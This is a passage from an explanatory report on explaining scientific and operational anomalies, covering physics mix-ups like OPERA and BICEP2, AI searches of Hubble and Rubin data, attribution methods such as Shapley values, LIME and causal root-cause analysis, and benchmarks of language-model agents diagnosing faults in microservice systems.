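OPERA's physicists found two faults by examining their equipment. An optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal to the main clock was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock that ran slightly fast had an effect of about 15 nanoseconds in the opposite direction. Together, the faults accounted for the early arrival.

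The team still had to show that the fibre had been loose while OPERA was collecting its data. They used records, kept for other reasons, of muons (particles created by cosmic rays) that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. The time between the two detections shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and returned to its earlier value when the physicists repaired the connection at the end of 2011. In May 2012 CERN sent another set of short pulses, and four detectors at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, measured speeds consistent with that of light. The teams reported this in June, nearly nine months after the first announcement.

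### Dust in front of the early universe

BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that measured the polarization, or direction of vibration, of radiation left over from the early universe. In March 2014 its team announced that it had found a swirling pattern in the polarization, like the one gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe would have left. The signal was more than five standard deviations above what the team expected without such waves.

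An instrument fault was one rival explanation. The team tested for it by splitting the data in many ways, for example by detector or by scanning direction, and subtracting one half from the other. A real pattern in the sky cancels out in such a test, while most instrument faults leave a residual signal. The team found no significant residual signal in these tests.

Dust in our own galaxy was the other serious competing explanation. Dust grains line up with magnetic fields and emit polarized light, and because the dust is really in the sky, its pattern cancels out in the same subtraction. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, 150 gigahertz, so it could not use colour to distinguish dust from a signal from the early universe. The team estimated the dust using models, one of which used data taken from a slide shown at a conference.

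The European satellite Planck had mapped the sky at several frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, where dust is much brighter relative to the ancient radiation. In September 2014, Planck's scientists reported that dust could account for the whole signal. The two teams then combined their data and in January 2015, ten months after the announcement, reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves, though such waves could still have contributed a smaller part of the pattern. BICEP2's team had measured the pattern correctly but misjudged its cause.

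### A signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

The Breakthrough Listen project looks for radio signals from other civilizations. In April and May 2019 it used the Parkes telescope in Australia to observe Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun. Software then searched the recordings for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, which natural sources are not known to produce, and found about four million.

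Nearly all such signals come from human technology. To remove them, the observers had regularly pointed the telescope away from the star, and the software discarded signals that were also present then, leaving about 5,000 candidates. In 2020 Shane Smith, a student intern, found one that looked worth pursuing, a signal near 982 megahertz that lasted for several hours, drifted slowly in frequency and appeared only when the telescope pointed at the star. The project named it blc1.

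The rival explanations were a transmitter near the star, a satellite or spacecraft, and electronics on the ground. A team led by Sofia Sheikh searched the full recordings for other signals that drifted the same way, and found dozens. Their frequencies were related to those of oscillators that commonly keep time in electronic equipment, and some were present when the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team concluded that blc1 was interference, produced when signals from local electronics mixed. The signal had faded by coincidence whenever the telescope moved off the star. Later observations of Proxima Centauri did not find the signal.

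The team published in October 2021, two and a half years after the Parkes recording. The team never identified the device responsible, but didn't need to, because the lookalikes had already shown what kind of source it was.

### The evidence that decided

A second instrument helped only when it did not share the suspected fault, as with the thermometers in neighbouring valleys. Measurements of CERN's first short pulses relied on the same clock and fibre as those of the long ones, whereas ICARUS had its own timing equipment. Planck helped because it observed at frequencies that BICEP2 did not. Even an independent instrument can mislead: wrong readings from the South Pole station made NASA's team doubt correct ones.

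Controls ruled out many explanations at once, but not all of them. Splitting BICEP2's data could expose a faulty detector but not dust. Pointing the Parkes telescope away from the star ruled out steady interference, but not interference that happened to fade whenever the telescope pointed away. Sheikh's team investigated blc1 further because it passed that test, while BICEP2's team announced its result before it had a good map of the dust.

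Knowledge of the apparatus mattered most at OPERA, where nothing in the neutrino data singled out one fibre from the other possible sources of delay. It also helped with blc1, where Sheikh's team had to recognize the frequencies of ordinary clock oscillators.

Three of the four investigations also depended on data that nobody had collected for the purpose, or that a stricter filter might have deleted. If Breakthrough Listen had kept only its best candidates, Sheikh's team could not have searched for lookalikes. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that later analysis cannot recover information that an experiment failed to capture. This is a constant problem at the Large Hadron Collider, which produces 40 million proton collisions a second. Automatic systems have only microseconds to select which collisions to keep, so people have to decide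 what might be interesting before they know which anomalies they will need to explain.

Much of the work that settled these anomalies was computation, including comparing muon times, searching for lookalikes and jointly analyzing the dust. Software could do more of that today. People chose which records to compare, arranged new measurements and, at OPERA, inspected the connection by hand.

These cases are famous because they were difficult, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary anomaly takes to explain. In most of them, the investigators also spent much of the time waiting for new data, and faster reasoning would not have shortened that wait. For example, some of the atmospheric measurements they needed could not be taken until the Antarctic spring of 1987.

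### A search through Hubble's archive

Each of the four investigations involved many specialists and a single anomaly. Astronomers now also handle anomalies in bulk, and they divide the work between software and people. *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts from the Hubble legacy* (O’Ryan and Gómez, 2025) describes a search of small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. A person viewing one image a second for eight hours a day would need about nine and a half years to see them all.

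O'Ryan and Gómez of the European Space Agency (ESA) call their software AnomalyMatch. They began with three images labelled as anomalies, all of planet-forming disks seen edge-on, which look like butterflies or hamburgers. They added 128 images labelled as normal, including ordinary galaxies, dense fields of stars and camera artefacts. The other images had no labels.

A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, trained on both labelled and unlabelled images. It learned to separate the two classes from the labelled images, and the training repeated the few anomalies often enough that the normal images did not dominate. For each unlabelled image, the network first classified a slightly altered copy. If its confidence was high, the training used that answer as a provisional label and taught the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy, so the network could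 learn from images that nobody had examined. O'Ryan and Gómez's *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (CERN Courier, 2026) lists cropping, flipping and inverting the brightness among the alterations.

After each round of training, the software ranked images by anomaly score. An expert looked at the highest-ranked ones, corrected the mistakes and added the new labels to the training data for the next round. The labelled set grew to 1,400 images, including 375 anomalies. Training the final version took less than four hours, and scoring the whole archive took two and a half days.

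The search was originally for planet-forming disks, but the expert's labels changed its target. Merging galaxies and gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc or ring) kept receiving high scores, and O'Ryan and Gómez decided to pursue them. The final search found no previously unknown planet-forming disks.

Training on these labels also led the network to treat some unusual images as normal. O'Ryan and Gómez note that many images they labelled normal, such as star fields with unusual patterns, are anomalous compared with the rest of the archive but of little value to astronomers. AnomalyMatch's score therefore reflects both how rare an image is and how interesting an expert found such images, which reduces the gap between statistical oddity and relevance that Ding and colleagues describe in bank fraud.

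### From 5,000 scores to 1,339 images

O'Ryan and Gómez took the 5,000 highest-scoring images in the archive. Many showed the same object, because the catalogue that supplied the positions often splits one large galaxy into several entries. The researchers removed any image within 10 arcseconds (a tiny angle on the sky) of another, which left 1,339.

O'Ryan then classified all of these himself. He judged each object by its shape and searched for anything within 3 arcseconds of it in SIMBAD, a database that links astronomical objects to published papers. Some galaxies extended beyond the edge of their image, so he also used the website ESASky to see the surrounding area. When he found no papers, he relied on shape alone and compared the object with examples that other astronomers had identified.

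| O'Ryan's classification | Images | Already in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Merging or interacting galaxies | 629 | 212 |
| Odd galaxies that fit no specific class | 164 | 60 |
| Normal objects | 163 | 60 |
| Candidate gravitational lenses around galaxies | 140 | 54 |
| Unclassifiable objects | 43 | 0 |
| Overlapping galaxies | 39 | 26 |
| Gravitational arcs around galaxy clusters | 39 | 19 |
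| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail streams of gas | 35 | 17 |
| Ten smaller classes | 84 | 36 |

The new finds include 417 mergers, 86 candidate lenses and 18 jellyfish galaxies. O'Ryan and Gómez report that 811 of the 1,339 objects (61%) were missing from the literature. The classes in the table imply 852, of which 103 are normal objects. By that count, about 750 unusual objects were new to the literature.

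The ESA/Hubble press release *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) says that more than 1,300 of the inspected objects were true anomalies. That count includes 163 that O'Ryan judged normal. Without them the total is 1,176, so about one in eight of the images that reached him was a false alarm.

### What the images could not settle

AnomalyMatch's scores run from 0 to 1, but they are uncalibrated and, like most anomaly scores, are not probabilities. More than a quarter of the labelled training images were anomalies, a far higher share than expected in the archive. O'Ryan and Gómez therefore used the scores only to rank the images. Experts can use the ranking to decide where to start, but it doesn't show how many anomalies rank below 5,000th, and nobody has inspected enough of those images to find out.

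The software also had no supporting data, such as distances or spectra, which show how an object's light is spread across wavelengths. This matters most for mergers, because two galaxies can appear to touch even when one lies far behind the other, and an image alone may not distinguish this from a real collision. Measuring each galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, would usually reveal the difference in distance.

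O'Ryan looked instead for tidal features, the tails and distortions that galaxies produce when their gravity pulls on each other. These are sensible evidence of a merger, but searching for them favours late mergers, in which the distortions are obvious. The candidate lenses are also hard to judge by appearance, because a spiral arm can look like a lensed arc. O'Ryan and Gómez say that confirming the lenses will take further observations or detailed modelling.

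For one false alarm, Gómez and O'Ryan mapped which pixels had raised the score of an ordinary galaxy. The pixels lay on its bright core and a loosely wound spiral arm, which resembled a tidal tail reaching towards a small neighbour. The map correctly located the source of the score, but the arm did not mean that the galaxies were merging.

Expert review improved the classifications by adding experience and a literature search. But for an object with no published record, O'Ryan had little more evidence than the software used. He was also the only classifier, so the study does not measure how often a second expert would have agreed with him.

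Some kinds of anomaly may never have reached him. O'Ryan and Gómez expect the software to miss objects whose shapes differ fundamentally from those in its training set. However, it gave a high score to a lensed quasar before it was trained on any. A lensed quasar is a very bright galactic core that appears as several images because a closer galaxy's gravity bends its light. After they added that one to the training set, the software found four more. Astronomers already knew of all five, and the quasars look somewhat like the lenses and mergers in the training set, so this is only modest evidence that the software can find objects unlike those it was trained on.

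The 43 unclassifiable objects are the clearest example of anomalies that were detected but not explained. Many look like jellyfish galaxies but lie outside the dense clusters where jellyfish galaxies form, and some may not be galaxies at all. O'Ryan and Gómez released the images so that other astronomers could investigate, and in March 2026 they still described the objects as unknown.

### Millions of alerts a night

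The objects in Hubble's archive will look much the same next year, but an exploding star may fade within weeks, and some events last only hours. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile looks for such changes by photographing the whole southern sky every few nights. Its software subtracts an earlier image from each new one and issues an alert for every source that has changed significantly.

In the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper*, Kocevski, Margutti and colleagues (2026) expect up to 10 million alerts a night, each sent within 60 seconds of the observation. If each person checked one alert a second, about 350 people would need eight hours to get through them after every clear night. They would still reach most alerts too late to respond to a fast event.

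Rubin's ten-year survey officially began on 30 June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Phil Marshall, the deputy director of operations, said then that the observatory had produced millions of alerts in the previous couple of months, which suggests a nightly average well below 10 million. In August, Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car, sitting on a mountain* (2026) put the maximum at seven million a night. Both nightly figures describe what the survey may produce at its busiest, not what it has produced so far.

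The alerts go first to brokers, automated services that filter and store them and add information from other sources. Duffy, Hook and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid*, name ALeRCE, Fink and the British broker Lasair as examples. Lasair uses a program called Sherlock, which compares each alert's position with catalogues of known objects and suggests the most likely type, such as a variable star or a supernova. Astronomers can then write filters that send them only the alerts they want.

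Sherlock does part of the interpretation by combining the alert with evidence that the original image did not contain. It works best for familiar causes. A flash at the position of a known variable star is probably that star, but a catalogue has no entry for a kind of event nobody has seen. Kocevski and colleagues say that brokers will also need models able to pick out previously unseen types.

Duffy and colleagues have automated another check, a comparison with a second telescope. Their prototype takes alerts from Lasair and searches for images of the same part of the sky taken by Euclid, a European space telescope that observes in visible and near-infrared light. They tested it on alerts from an older survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility, because they built it before Rubin's full survey began. For one supernova, SN 2024pvw, Euclid had recorded the explosion about three days before any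 telescope on the ground detected it, which narrowed down when the star exploded. Even when Euclid has not recorded the event, its sharper images can help astronomers identify the galaxy where it happened.

The prototype thus automatically brings in data from another instrument or an earlier time, as scientists did with Planck's maps for BICEP2 and the old muon records for OPERA. It can do this because its designers had already decided which comparison would be useful. They also set it to skip alerts that Sherlock labels as variable stars or active galactic nuclei, which are galaxy cores powered by black holes. This saves a great deal of work, but the prototype will never check a new kind of event that Sherlock mistakes for a variable star. The broker still stores the alert, so an astronomer could find the mistake later, perhaps after the event has faded.

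New observations are harder to provide in bulk. Kocevski and colleagues report that the main limit on this field is shifting from finding events to following them up, and that telescope time for spectroscopy is severely short. A spectrum can show what an exploding star contains and how fast its material is moving, which often identifies the type of explosion when brightness alone cannot.

Radio telescope time is also scarce. *Rubin Observatory Alerts*, from the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, explains how astronomers can request observations with the Very Large Array in New Mexico. They choose an alert and submit a scientific justification, and the observatory evaluates requests once a day. An accepted target gets up to two minutes of observation if a gap opens in the schedule within 48 hours. Otherwise, the request expires.

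## What do automatic explanations add to an alarm?

A ranked list of alerts shows an astronomer which ones are oddest, but not what is odd about them. Several kinds of software try to explain this. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the anomaly score. Causal attribution uses a map of the system to trace an anomaly to the part where it began. Language models describe in words what looks unusual. Any of these can save a reviewer time but can also suggest the wrong cause.

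### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose the mountain station sends temperature and humidity, and its detector gives tonight's readings an anomaly score of 12. To find out how much each reading matters, an engineer can replace it with a typical value and run the detector again. These invented scores cover the four combinations:

| Temperature | Humidity | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's | Tonight's | 12 |
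| Tonight's | Typical | 6 |
| Typical | Tonight's | 2 |
| Typical | Typical | 0 |

If all inputs start at typical values, restoring tonight's temperature adds 6 to the score, and then restoring the humidity adds another 6. In the opposite order, humidity adds 2 and temperature adds 10. An input's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the average of what it adds over all orders. Here it is 8 for temperature and 4 for humidity, which add up to the total increase of 12. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so when there are many inputs, software usually averages over a sample of orders.

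LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many copies of the observation, alters randomly chosen parts of each copy and runs the detector on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if LIME left that part unchanged and 0 if LIME altered it, and the weight w measures the part's importance. Copies that resemble the original count more, because the formula only has to work near the original.

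If all four rows of the table count equally, LIME gives temperature a weight of 8 and humidity a weight of 4, the same as the Shapley values. If each altered reading halves how much a row counts, the weights become about 8.7 and 4.7. Both sets of weights describe the detector correctly, but LIME calculates them without using knowledge of thermometers or weather.

### Explaining odd galaxies

Ortiz and Boquien (2025), in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, applied LIME to galaxy spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They trained a neural network to compress and rebuild spectra, using data from a sample of 728,133. The network rebuilds common features well and unusual ones badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt spectrum can serve as an anomaly score. To explain a score, they divided the spectrum into segments, made 5,000 copies with random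 segments dimmed by 10%, and fitted a weight for each segment's effect on the score.

They then sorted 1,818 highly anomalous spectra into seven groups, putting spectra with similar weights together. Three groups (1,244 spectra) consisted mainly of galaxies forming stars vigorously. Two groups (441 spectra) contained mostly noise and data errors. In the last two (133 spectra), a bright line of light from oxygen was partly missing.

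Ortiz and Boquien traced the missing light to their own software, which cut a narrow band out of every spectrum to remove a glow from the night sky. The expansion of the universe shifts the oxygen line to the edge of that band in galaxies at certain distances. They found this fault by following the weights, but the weights also peaked at the same oxygen line in one of the groups of real, extreme galaxies. To tell a processing error from an unusual galaxy, they had to inspect the spectra and know what their software had removed.

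The explanations also depended on LIME's settings. With 100 altered copies instead of 5,000, the weights were noisy and unreliable. Too few segments blurred narrow lines into their surroundings, and too many produced noise. Changing the amount of dimming made little difference, but replacing segments with a poorly chosen constant made ordinary parts of the spectrum look important. Replacing each segment with its own average created a peak where data were missing.

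Ortiz and Boquien judged the explanations largely by whether they were stable and highlighted what an astronomer would find unusual. This is reasonable, but it could count against a correct explanation when the detector relies on something an astronomer would not expect.

Gangler and colleagues found a detector that did this. They used an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the data at a random value of a random feature. Unusual items end up alone after only a few splits. The method's "anomaly signatures" credit each split to the feature it used. If a split reduces the number of items in a branch from n to m, its contribution is

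1 − E(n) + E(m)

where E(n) is the average number of splits needed to isolate one item among n. A split that separates an item from 99 others at once contributes about −7.4, because it does the work of more than eight ordinary splits. A split that removes only one of the 99 contributes about +1. The features with the most negative averages did the most to isolate the item.

The data were 2,485 supernova spectra, in which every brightness value came with an uncertainty estimate. The most anomalous spectrum was visibly noisy, so a person would probably have attributed the anomaly to its jagged brightness values. The signatures showed that the trees had isolated it mainly by its uncertainty values.

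Gangler and colleagues also grouped 232 of the most anomalous spectra by signature. Four of the five groups had the signature of noise, which left an expert with 39 spectra to read, about a sixth of the total. Skipping the other 193 is safe only if they contained nothing interesting, and the researchers do not report checking this.

### When the oddest reading is a symptom

Feature attribution can accurately describe what a detector responded to and still point to the wrong part of the system. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives the example of a ventilation unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently. The visible symptom was an airflow reading far above its set level, so an attribution that correctly identified the airflow would still send a technician to the wrong sensor.

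The same paper compares attribution methods on anomalies with known explanations, from the ventilation unit and an aircraft. LIME and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, made larger errors than integrated gradients, which adds up changes in the score along a path from a normal observation to the anomalous one. The choice of method can therefore affect even the answer to which inputs were odd.

Automatic explanations can also miss the anomaly when a model predicts one quantity from others and raises an alarm if the prediction is far off. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) calls LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients "deviation-agnostic" in this setting, meaning that they ignore the gap between the prediction and the actual value. If a model uses the date and hour to predict 5 °C and the thermometer reads −15 °C, these methods explain why the model expected 5 °C but not the 20 °C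 gap.

### Tracing an outlier to its source

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, ask how likely the outlier would have been if a particular component had behaved normally. They begin with an anomaly score that is comparable across quantities measured in different units:

S(x) = −log P(g(X) ≥ g(x))

Here g measures how extreme a value is, for example by its distance from the average, and P is the probability that a normal observation is at least that extreme. A one-in-a-thousand value scores 6.9 whether it is a delay or a temperature.

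The method needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects, and an equation for each quantity that includes a noise term for influences not shown in the graph. The software first calculates the noise values from the readings. It then replaces a component's noise value with random draws from its normal range and calculates how likely such an extreme result would be. The more the probability falls, the more that component contributed. Since the answer depends on which components the software has already replaced, it averages the component's contribution over every possible order of replacement, as Shapley values do.

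*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, uses a two-component example to show why the graph matters. X is a database's delay, and Y is the delay users see on a website. Y = X + N, where N is the delay the website adds. X and N are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so negative values mean faster than usual.

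Suppose a fault raises X to 2 while N is 1, which makes Y equal to 3. The database is this slow 2.3% of the time and the website 1.7% of the time. The website is the stronger outlier, so anyone who simply looks for the most unusual component will blame it.

Replacing the database's delay, X, with normal draws while keeping N at 1 reduces the probability of a delay this long from 100% to 2.3%. Replacing N while keeping X at 2 reduces it only to 16%. Replacing both reduces it to 1.7%, which corresponds to a score of 4.1. Averaging over the two orders of replacement assigns 3.0 of that score to the database and 1.1 to the website.

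If the website itself were at fault, users could see exactly the same delay:

| | Database fault | Website fault |
|---|---|---|
| Database delay, X | 2 | 0 |
| Delay added by the website, N | 1 | 3 |
| Delay users see, Y | 3 | 3 |
| Database's share of the score | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Website's share of the score | 1.1 | 5.0 |

The negative share means that an average database delay made such a slow page less likely.

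Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical online shop in which four services are slow for one customer. The method assigns 58% of the website's outlier score to the website itself and 40% to the database. The buying and shipping services are also slow but get only 1% each, which suggests that they mostly pass on delays from the database.

They also analysed four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a measuring station just below where three English rivers meet. The method attributed the flow almost entirely to the rivers upstream. This is sensible, but the method could not trace the flow further back to heavy rain, because the data did not include rainfall. A "root cause" found this way is only the earliest cause that someone has measured and included in the graph.

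### When the graph is wrong or missing

In simulations with the correct graph, Budhathoki and colleagues' method ranked causes better than sorting components by how odd they were. Its rankings got worse as the researchers deleted arrows from the graph, but even with 40% of the arrows missing, it did no worse than the simpler method. The researchers warn against generalizing from this, because there is no reason to expect sensible results if the equations themselves are badly wrong.

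Suhr and colleagues tested their own causal method on data from laboratory devices whose causal graph is known. With the correct graph, the method found 90% of the root causes of medium-strength disturbances. It did worse with a graph learned from data, and in that case a Shapley method that uses no graph outperformed it on strong disturbances. The devices' short causal chains may have helped the Shapley method, because symptoms could not appear many steps from their source.

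Their method also assumes that a recorded value does not affect the system it measures. Control systems often break this assumption. If a ventilation unit uses its thermometer to set the airflow, a false reading changes the actual airflow.

To explain anomalies, a causal model's equations also have to describe extreme conditions that the training data seldom include, as Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*. For anomalies with a single dominant cause, they propose simpler methods, one of which needs no causal graph and just looks for the highest anomaly score.

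This shortcut has some theoretical support. Janzing and colleagues prove that when one quantity's score is at least c, the probability that another's is at least c + Δ is at most e^(−Δ), so an outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. For a lead of 5 points the limit is below 1%, which is good evidence that the weaker outlier did not cause the stronger one. The shortcut fails in the database example, where the website led by only 0.3 points. The limit for that lead is 74%, so the ranking was weak evidence.

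Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, also do not need a known graph, and they allow components to affect each other in loops. Their method returns a shortlist that contains the true root causes and may include other components in the same loops. The disturbance must be strong and must spread through the system according to the usual linear equations.

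### Reasons written by a language model

Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify telescope detections as real or artefacts and to explain each answer. For every detection, the model received a new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. It also had written instructions, which included guidance that real sources appear round and that streaks are usually artefacts. For each of three sky surveys, it had 15 examples with explanations by astronomers.

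Gemini classified 94.1% of detections correctly for Pan-STARRS, 93.4% for MeerLICHT and 91.9% for ATLAS, an average of about 93%. Specialised neural networks often exceed 98%, but they need far more labelled examples. About one in eight of the MeerLICHT detections that Gemini classified as real were artefacts. When the researchers repeated the MeerLICHT test about six months later, accuracy had risen to 96.2%. Google had updated the model without changing its name, so a pipeline that depends on such a model needs regular retesting.

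Twelve astronomers graded the explanations for 200 MeerLICHT detections from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (a perfectly coherent description). The average was above 4, and explanations of correct classifications tended to get higher grades than explanations of incorrect ones. Gemini also graded its own explanations, and its low grades often coincided with mistakes. The researchers added some of these difficult cases to the examples, which raised its accuracy on the MeerLICHT data from 93.4% to 96.7%.

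The astronomers checked Gemini's explanations only against the images. Their grades are good evidence that the descriptions were accurate, but they do not show that the features described determined the classification. The requested output format also put the classification before the explanation. Language models generate their output in order, so if Gemini followed this format, the written explanation could not have influenced the classification.

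A more direct test would be to alter the feature that the explanation mentions, as LIME does with parts of a spectrum. If Gemini's explanation for rejecting a detection is that the source is elongated, a researcher could make the source round and change nothing else. If Gemini still rejected the detection, the elongation was probably not decisive.

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on a harder task, sorting 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility into artefacts, asteroids, supernovae, active galactic nuclei and variable stars. Each alert came with images and measurements. Every model read the measurements perfectly, but the best, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, classified only 60.6% of the alerts correctly. Human experts classified about 31% of a small subset correctly. Each alert came from the first detection of an object,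 so neither people nor models could see how its brightness changed later.

The models' ratings of their own reasoning were often uninformative. Eleven of the 13 configurations gave themselves an average of at least 4 out of 5 on more than 90% of alerts. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reconsider 35 alerts it had been unsure about, it raised its ratings but changed no classifications. When Claude Opus 4.7 reconsidered its own uncertain cases, it corrected some mistakes and introduced none.

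### Faster triage and plausible mistakes

Automatic explanations are most useful in practice when there are far more alarms than people can read. Ortiz and Boquien's software takes less than a second per explanation on one processor core, so 100 cores could explain a million spectra in about two and a half hours. Written descriptions also let astronomers search a night's detections for, say, new sources near galaxies, but they are slower and more expensive to produce. Stoppa and colleagues estimated that running a large commercial model on every Rubin alert could cost thousands of dollars a night and suggested using it only on interesting or ambiguous cases.

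Explanations can also make mistakes easier to spot, as the missing oxygen light did for Ortiz and Boquien. If the explanation describes a round source but the image shows a streak, a reviewer can see the error at once. Testing whether reviewers catch more errors this way requires experiments on people.

An explanation can match the data but name the wrong cause. One of the examples written for Gemini describes a source that is present in both images and has brightened, and concludes that it is a variable star. An active galactic nucleus can look the same as a variable star in two images. In Chen and colleagues' test, every model correctly identified fewer than 8% of the active galactic nuclei and usually labeled them variable stars. An astronomer grading such a mistaken explanation against the images could find nothing wrong with it.

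A longer record of the object's brightness could help correct the mistake. But Stoppa and colleagues' instructions gave variable stars a low priority for further observation, so wrongly labeling an object a variable star would also make astronomers less likely to collect that record.

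## How well do AI agents diagnose the causes of anomalies?

An agent can look up more records before it answers, which might prevent some of the mistakes that language models made with telescope alerts. Software operations are a good place to test how well agents find causes, because researchers can cause a fault on purpose and so know the right answer. They overload a processor or disrupt a network link, record the output of the system's monitors, and ask an agent what went wrong.

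The usual test system is an online shop or ticket-booking site built from microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. When one fails, the services that call it slow down or return errors, and so do the services that call those. The most severe alerts may come from a healthy service several steps away from the fault. In root cause analysis, engineers search for the original fault using telemetry, which consists of metrics (measurements such as processor load), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a request's path through the services).

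### From alerts to a ranked list

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) gave language models a deliberately simple version of this task. Ordinary detection software first turned the telemetry into alerts. It flagged error messages, rare log messages, and any metric that moved more than three standard deviations from its average, and it used an isolation forest to flag slow or failed calls between services.

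The researchers also mapped by hand, from each system's documentation and configuration files, which services call which and which machine runs each service. An agent could not see the whole map at once. It had tools that listed a component's alerts, its neighbours within a chosen number of steps, or every path between two components, and it had to give a reason for each use.

After each result, the agent decides where to look next. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a database behind a train-ticket site has become read-only, but the agent is told only that payments are failing. The failing payments are a symptom, so to find the cause the agent has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service, and check that service's logs for rejected writes.

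In Riddell and colleagues' test, the agent finished by listing three hypotheses, most likely first. For each, it gave a component, a type of fault, how the fault spread and a justification. A diagnosis counted as correct if both the component and the type of fault were right.

### 48,000 simulated diagnoses

Riddell and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download and run on 300 faults from two systems, in 48,000 runs. Qwen 3 32B performed best overall. In the smaller system, which had 24 components and five types of fault, the model's three hypotheses included the correct diagnosis 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. In the larger system, which had 60 components and 15 types of fault, the figures were 9% and 0.4%. The model's first hypothesis was correct 31% of the time in the smaller system and 3.5% in the larger one.

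Models that received all the alerts and the whole map at once, and answered in a single pass, often did as well as models that could investigate with tools. The smallest models did much worse when they had to write a plan and then carry it out. Llama 3.2, for example, included the right component among its three guesses 31% of the time in a single pass but only 5% of the time with a plan. Leaving out the alerts from traces often improved the results, because the models concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service runs on.

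To find out why diagnoses failed, the researchers studied 170 of the agents' outputs and identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure. They then used GPT-5 to look for these in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Four most clearly predicted a wrong answer: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When one of these was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause an agent both to repeat steps and to get the answer wrong.

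### The same model in different software

Stronger models do much better, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on two public collections of faults, OpenRCA and RCAEval. Each model ran in several harnesses, programs that supply a model with tools, instructions and memory. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first answer was completely right.

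| Model | mABC | RCA-Agent | General coding agent | OpsHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 51.2 | 66.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.5 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 48.4 |

mABC and RCA-Agent are designed specifically for root cause analysis. The general coding agent was Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex for the other models. OpsHarness is Huang and colleagues' addition to those general agents. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 9% to 66% across harnesses, so a test of one model in one harness is weak evidence of what the model can do. Each score comes from only about 120 test cases, so small differences are unreliable, but most of the differences here are large. The 66% score is not an upper limit, because Huang and colleagues left out the most expensive models, such as Claude Opus.

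The general agent made one of its mistakes, in a telecom system, because it didn't know how often a count of network errors jumps when nothing is wrong. It blamed the machine whose count had jumped the most, but that count is always noisy when the system is busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had risen by less but from almost zero.

Human engineers make the same kind of mistake. At a large cloud company, an engineer saw the number of active sessions on a database fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. The cause was a different component, where processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer noted that the session count was unreliable, and six days later used the experience to solve a similar problem quickly.

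OpsHarness automates this note-taking. After a diagnosis, the user tells it whether the answer was right and what the true cause was. The software compares successful investigations with failed ones and proposes new rules. It keeps a change only if the change improves accuracy or cost on the cases it came from and does no harm on a separate set. In the last of 12 batches of cases, average accuracy was 83% with both checks, 43% with no learning, and 33% without the second check, when the software could adopt any rule that helped on its source cases.

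Without this learning, OpsHarness raised GPT-5.5's score only from 51.2% to 52.8%, so nearly all of the improvement for that model came from past incidents whose causes were already known. In a working company, engineers have to supply those causes. Most of the remaining mistakes were on types of fault that were new to the software, where past incidents help least.

### Correct answers with missing evidence

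An agent can name the right cause of a fault without having established it. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 754 faults of 57 types in an online shop and a train-ticket site. They recorded how each broken system responded to diagnostic queries and replayed the responses, so that every agent investigated the same incident. They also listed the facts an investigator would need to establish for each fault, allowing agents to establish them in different orders or with equivalent evidence.

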